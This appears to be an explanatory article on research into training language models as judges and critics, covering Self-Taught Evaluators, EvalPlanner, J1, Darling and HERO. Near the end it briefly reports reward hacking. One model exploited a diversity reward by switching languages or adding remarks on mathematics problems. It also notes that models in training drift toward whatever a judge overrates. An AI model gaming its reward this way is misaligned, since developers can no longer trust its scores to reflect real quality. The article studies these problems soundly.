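GPT-4 could also miss errors that Shepherd caught. One question asked for papers whose authors share the same full name, and the answer listed people called "Frank Frank" and "John John". Only Shepherd's critique questioned the answer, and it was worded like a forum user's complaint: "I'm not sure if the answers to my questions are right." GPT-4 rated this critique 2 out of 7 and rated SelFee's, which called the answer informative, 6.

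The evaluation measured which critiques judges liked. Its biggest gap is that the team did not test whether a model's answers improved when it revised them with Shepherd's help, which is the main reason to want a critic. Later work on critics has had the same problem with false alarms as Shepherd. In 2024 OpenAI researchers trained CriticGPT to find bugs in code. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported some that did not exist. People working with it caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false reports.

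### Work on attention

While she was developing evaluators such as *Self-Taught Evaluators*, Wang also worked with Jason Weston on attention, the mechanism a language model uses to weight earlier words when predicting the next one. *Contextual Position Encoding* (Golovneva, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lets a model measure distance in units such as sentences instead of tokens (words or pieces of words), which makes it easier to locate the previous sentence, for example. *Multi-Token Attention* (2025) lets a model search for several things at once, for example to find a block of text that contains two particular letters, a task on which standard attention often fails.

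## Training language models to judge answers

Shepherd wrote critiques, but developers more often need to know which of two answers is better, so they can train and rank models. One option is LLM-as-a-Judge, in which a language model compares the answers, usually writes out its reasoning, and picks the better one. From 2024, Wang worked on training such judges without human preference labels. Jason Weston co-authored all five papers below, and Xian Li co-authored the first three.

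### Self-Taught Evaluators

Human preference data go out of date because people labelled the answers of older, weaker models. *Self-Taught Evaluators* (Wang, Kulikov and colleagues, August 2024) replaced these labels with pairs of answers, one of them designed to be worse. For example, a user might ask, "A coat costs $80 after a 20% discount. What was the original price?"

1. Select requests. A language model sorts a large pool of real user requests by type, and the team keeps those that need reasoning. This left 20,582 requests from WildChat, a collection of people's conversations with a chatbot.
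2. Write a normal answer. A model answers the coat question: $100.
3. Write a worse answer. The model changes the question to "A coat costs $80 before a 20% discount. What is the sale price?" and answers that one: $64. This is right for the altered question and wrong for the original, so the program can label $100 as the better answer without asking anyone.
4. Sample judgments. The judge receives the original question with both answers in random order and writes 15 separate judgments, each with reasoning and a verdict.
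5. Filter. The program discards every judgment that picks $64 and keeps one of the others at random. If all 15 pick $64, it drops the pair.
6. Fine-tune. The starting or "seed" model, Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct, trains on the judgments that survived. The result is the judge for the next round, which repeats steps 4 to 6. Each round's training starts again from the seed model.

Using altered questions to produce bad answers gave a judge that scored 83.8 on RewardBench, a benchmark that tests how often an evaluator picks the better of two answers, compared with 80.7 when the team simply asked a model for a bad answer.

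Sampling 15 times saves pairs that the judge usually gets wrong. If it is right 10% of the time on a particular pair and the samples are independent, the chance of at least one correct verdict is

1 − 0.9^15 ≈ 0.79

compared with 0.10 for a single try. The 10% has to apply to that pair. If the judge is always right on one pair in ten and always wrong on the other nine, extra samples don't help.

The filter's weakness is that it checks only the verdict. A judgment that picks $100 because it is a rounder number passes as easily as one that picks $100 after checking that 20% off leaves $80. With only two options, even a judge that guesses will almost certainly pick the intended winner at least once in 15 tries.

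A training example in the paper has this problem. The user asked for the percentage difference between 16,200 and 12,000, and both answers gave 35% with the same calculation. One used the term "percentage difference" and the other "percentage increase". The judgment gave both answers full marks for accuracy, relevance and clarity, but favored the first for its slightly more specific wording. The altered question was presumably about the percentage increase, which is also 35%, so neither answer was really worse, and training on such a judgment rewards the model for making up a reason to prefer one.

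*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) addresses this problem by rewarding the judge's reasoning as well as its verdict. A second model, trained on human critiques, rates the reasoning on pairs that have no human critique. A wrong verdict receives 0 regardless of the reasoning, while a correct one receives 1 plus a possible bonus. The drawback is that the method needs human feedback again.

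### How well the method worked

The team compared its judge with models trained on HelpSteer2, a set of about 10,000 human annotations. The scores are percentages on RewardBench.

| Evaluator | Overall | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed model | 75.4 | 97.6 | 58.9 | 69.2 | 78.5 |
| Self-taught, round 1 | 83.9 | 98.3 | 69.0 | 85.7 | 82.6 |
| Self-taught, round 5 | 88.3 | 96.6 | 84.2 | 91.5 | 81.0 |
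| Judge with human labels, round 1 | 85.6 | 96.9 | 70.0 | 88.8 | 86.7 |
| Judge with human labels, round 3 | 87.0 | 95.0 | 74.2 | 91.2 | 87.8 |
| Classifier with human labels | 88.8 | 91.3 | 80.3 | 92.8 | 90.7 |

Taking the most common verdict from 32 judgments raised the self-taught model's score to 88.7, almost equal to that of the classifier, which outputs a score without reasoning and needs much less compute. Human labels gave better results than the synthetic pairs after one round of training, and the synthetic pairs overtook them only after further rounds.

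The self-taught judge's lead over the judge trained on human labels comes from the Chat Hard category. Many pairs in that category contain an answer to a similar but different instruction. Wang and her colleagues made their worse answers the same way, so the test resembled the training. The judge gained only 2.5 points over the seed model on Reasoning, even though every training request came from the reasoning category. It may have learned to detect when an answer addresses the wrong question, which doesn't help much with finding a faulty step in a proof.

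Agreement with people improved less consistently. On MT-Bench, a set of human comparisons of chatbot answers, it rose from 77.8% to 78.9%, about the same as GPT-4's 79.1%. On held-out HelpSteer2 data, it rose from 65.5% to 71.0%. The judge also had a position bias, so its verdict depended on the order of the answers. Its RewardBench score was 85.5 when the better answer always came first and 91.1 when it always came second, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order.

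The name "self-taught" is only partly accurate. People wrote the requests, and Mixtral, an open model from the French company Mistral AI, sorted them, wrote both answers in every pair and produced the judgments for the first round. Llama's own judgments were used only from the second round. In a separate test, Llama wrote both the answers and the judgments, and the score after one round was 81.4, compared with 83.9 with Mixtral, so about 70% of the first-round gain didn't depend on Mixtral. But the method also needs a seed model that is, in the paper's words, "already reasonably aligned to human (or legal/policy) preferences", and such models are usually trained on human feedback. The method therefore still benefits from earlier human labels, although it doesn't need new ones.

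Wang and colleagues list other limitations. A judge that writes out its reasoning takes more computation to run than a model that only outputs a score. They tested only a 70-billion-parameter model, and only on comparing two answers, not on scoring single answers. They measured only accuracy, not the computation required.

### Planning the evaluation first

The 2024 judge typically assessed answers against a short list of criteria, such as accuracy and clarity. These criteria suit an essay better than a mathematical proof. Wang was the last author of *Learning to Plan & Reason for Evaluation with Thinking-LLM-as-a-Judge* (Saha, Li and colleagues, 2025), which describes EvalPlanner, a judge trained to write its own evaluation plan for each request.

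EvalPlanner writes the plan from the request alone, so the plan can't favour either answer. For the coat question, a plan might be to calculate the original price, compare each answer with it and then check the explanation. The judge then carries out the plan on both answers and gives a verdict.

Nobody labels the plans as good or bad. The training data consist of 17,588 WildChat pairs from *Self-Taught Evaluators* and 4,141 pairs of right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems. For each pair, the model writes five plans and carries out each one eight times, four times with each order of the answers. The program sorts these 40 attempts by whether the verdict was right. The model first trains on some of the correct attempts, then on pairs of attempts through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which makes a preferred text more likely and a rejected text less likely. In each pair, the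 preferred attempt has a correct verdict and the rejected one has a wrong verdict. Some pairs of attempts share a plan and differ only in how the model carried it out, while others have different plans. Plans that often lead to wrong verdicts appear more often in rejected attempts, so the model becomes less likely to write similar ones.

EvalPlanner scored 93.9 on RewardBench, a record at the time for judges that write out their reasoning. A second round of DPO, using attempts from the updated model, raised the score from 92.3 to 93.9. Using all the data in a single round gave 92.5.

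A smaller experiment suggests that most of the improvement came from DPO, which trained the model on its failures as well as its successes. A model trained to give verdicts without any reasoning scored 86.2, and one trained on correct plans and reasoning scored 86.8. Adding DPO raised the score to 90.5.

The flaw in the 2024 filter remained, because a correct verdict still counted as a success however the judge reached it. In the paper's main example, the user wants the name and type of a restaurant from a text about "a French pub called The Phoenix". EvalPlanner's plan gave "French pub" as the correct type, and the judge then faulted both answers for writing "pub", although that is a reasonable answer. It still picked the right winner, because the losing answer added a location and a price that the user didn't ask for.

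### J1 and position bias

The next project, *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025), used reinforcement learning throughout. A program usually can't check a judge's verdict, because which answer is better is often a matter of opinion. But if one answer is made worse on purpose, the verdict is either right or wrong. *J1* used this to give judges a checkable reward, with the same roughly 22,000 pairs of answers as EvalPlanner. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

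For each pair, the judge writes a group of judgments. A correct verdict gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one gets 0. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each reward with the group's average. If six of eight verdicts are correct, the average is 0.75. The correct judgments score 0.25 above it and become somewhat more likely, while the wrong ones score 0.75 below it and become much less likely. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that pair. J1 learns from new judgments as its parameters change, whereas EvalPlanner trained on large batches of stored attempts.

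To reduce position bias, the team trained the judge on both orders of every pair of answers. In one version, the judge was rewarded only if it was right in both orders. On a set of questions with known answers, this lowered the share of verdicts that changed with the order from 36.8% to 28.7% for the 8-billion-parameter model. The 70-billion-parameter model, trained on both orders but without that stricter reward, still changed its verdict with the order on about a fifth of the pairs.

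Another version scores one answer at a time from 0 to 10, so the order of the answers can't bias it. It was trained on the same pairs and was rewarded when it gave the better answer the higher score. Its drawback is ties, which occurred on 8% to 17% of pairs, depending on the model and the test. With 70 billion parameters, it was right on 65.0% of the questions with known answers. The version that compares two answers was right in both orders on 61.2%.

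The table below compares the larger judges with Llama 3.3, the starting model for J1 and this version of EvalPlanner, and with DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model from January 2025. JudgeBench contains difficult questions on subjects such as mathematics and coding. FollowBenchEval tests whether a judge notices when an answer breaks an instruction, such as a word limit. On these two tests, a judge gets credit only if it chooses correctly with the answers shown in both orders. PPE Preference contains about 10,000 choices by people who compared chatbots online.

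| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | FollowBenchEval | PPE Preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70B | 85.4 | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 |
| Self-Taught Evaluator | 90.0 | 48.3 | 46.8 | – |
| EvalPlanner, 70B | 93.8 | 56.6 | 65.4 | 65.6 |
| J1, 70B | 93.3 | 60.0 | 69.3 | 66.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.6 | 68.9 | 71.7 | 68.0 |

The Self-Taught Evaluator in the table is apparently a later version than the one in the 2024 paper, since its RewardBench score is higher. On JudgeBench it did no better than guessing at random and keeping the same answer in both orders, which would score about 50%. Its high RewardBench score was therefore a poor guide to its performance on hard questions. EvalPlanner and J1 were clearly better there. The difference between those two could be due to chance, because JudgeBench has only 350 pairs and FollowBenchEval 205.

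None of this training noticeably improved how well the 70-billion-parameter judges matched people's preferences. EvalPlanner and J1 both score within half a point of Llama 3.3 on PPE Preference. There may have been little to gain, since people disagree with each other and even DeepSeek-R1 reached only 68.0%. The result is also consistent with the training data, which trained the judges to recognise wrong or irrelevant answers but did not show which of two good answers people prefer.

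Whitehouse and colleagues write that J1 beats DeepSeek-R1 on subjective tasks. This is true of the Chat Hard and Safety categories of RewardBench, but DeepSeek-R1 is ahead on PPE Preference. The team also used RewardBench to choose the final version of J1, which somewhat inflates its score there.

### Rewards for varied and correct answers

Wang's two later papers are about using evaluators to train other models. A model that learns to produce the highest-scoring answer tends to give the same answer every time. Llama 3.3, which Meta had already post-trained, answered "Amazon" all four times it was asked where to shop for a leather wallet.

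Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, changed the reward to encourage variety. Wang was the last of eight authors and one of the two contacts for the paper, which suggests that she supervised the project. The first two authors were interns at Meta. Their method, called Darling, generates several answers to a request and uses a classifier to group those that mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other answers that differ from it. If two of four jokes about programming use the same pun on "bug", each of those two differs from two of the other three and gets 2/3, while the remaining jokes get 1. The reward is

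reward = quality × diversity

where a reward model supplies the quality score and the diversity score is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. For mathematics, quality is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so an original but wrong answer earns nothing.

Training an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on quality alone reduced its average number of distinct answers on NoveltyBench, a test of variety, from 5.28 to 2.08. With Darling, the average was 5.49. Darling also had a higher win rate on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o as the judge (55.2% compared with 48.7%). In competition mathematics, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with Darling solved 26.9% of problems on the first try, compared with 23.4% with ordinary training, and 61.0% within 128 tries, compared with 53.4%. The mathematics results are more convincing because a program checked the answers.

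The writing results depend heavily on which model judges them. With GPT-4o as the judge, training on quality alone raised the Llama model's win rate on the creative prompts of Arena-Hard from 7.1% to 61.1%. On EQ-Bench, another creative-writing test, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge, its rating rose only from 636 to 659. The prompts and scales differ, but the gap is so large that the writing probably improved less than the first result implies. Darling raised the EQ-Bench rating to 905, which is better evidence for the method. Darling also changed the wallet answers to Fossil, Bellroy, Coach and Bellroy again, each with several lines of reasons, even though the user had asked for a single suggestion without the thought process.

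When the team rewarded unusual word sequences instead of differences in meaning, the model exploited this on mathematics problems by switching languages or adding remarks about how hard the problem was.

Wang's most recent paper on this subject appears to be *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, October 2025), which lists Wang fourth of eight authors. It combined a reward model with a rule-based checker, a program that compares an answer with the known solution. On 250 mathematics problems with awkward answer formats, the best checker accepted 68.4% of the correct answers and none of the wrong ones. A reward model with a low threshold accepted 91.7% of the correct answers but also 46.4% of the wrong ones.

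The team's method, HERO, lets the checker decide which of two ranges a reward falls in and the reward model decide where in that range:

- rejected answers: −α + 2αs
- accepted answers: (1 − β) + 2βs

Here *s* is the reward model's score, rescaled to run from 0 to 1 separately within the rejected and accepted answers, and α and β set the width of each range. If both are 0.1, rejected answers earn between −0.1 and 0.1 and accepted ones between 0.9 and 1.1. A fluent wrong answer that the checker rejects can't outscore a correct one that it accepts. If the checker rejects every attempt at a hard problem, GRPO can still train the model on the differences in the reward model's scores. HERO also gives more weight to problems where those scores vary widely.

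A 4-billion-parameter model trained with HERO scored 66.3 on problems that are hard to check, compared with 57.1 when trained with the checker alone and 54.6 with the reward model alone. But HERO can't fully correct the checker's mistakes, because a correct answer that the checker rejects stays in the lower range no matter how highly the reward model scores it.

### From benchmarks to training

A judge that scores well on a benchmark can still be a poor source of rewards. A benchmark contains a fixed set of answers that nobody has adapted to the judge, but a model in training produces thousands of answers and drifts toward whatever the judge overrates. *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier research found a notable gap between judges' benchmark scores and their usefulness in reinforcement learning. In March 2026, Liu, Yu and colleagues wrote that reasoning judges do better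 on benchmarks, but that nobody had systematically examined how well they work for training. *Self-Taught Evaluators* measured only accuracy, and Saha and colleagues left the use of EvalPlanner as a reward model to future work.

Five of Wang's co-authors on J1 have since taken up that problem in *RLLM*, a paper Wang did not co-author. Whitehouse, Saha and colleagues use a reasoning language model as the reward model for post-training. They argue that reward models that output only a score are easier to exploit, and that rule-based checkers need correct answers, which are often unavailable.

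Judges trained on the answers of weaker models have trouble with the answers of newer, stronger ones, so synthetic pairs go out of date as human labels do, although they are cheaper to replace. Benchmarks need replacing too. *RewardBench 2* (Malik and colleagues, 2026), a successor to RewardBench, uses new human-written prompts, whereas most such tests reuse prompts from existing evaluations.

In their August 2026 survey, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues describe judges' scores as proxies for what developers want. They warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance on independent measures stagnates or declines. They also point out that even with less human supervision, people still provide the goals, initial data, tools and safety limits. In Wang's projects, people wrote the WildChat requests and the mathematics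 problems with their solutions, and annotators labelled the examples used to train Darling's first classifier to tell whether two answers meant the same thing.
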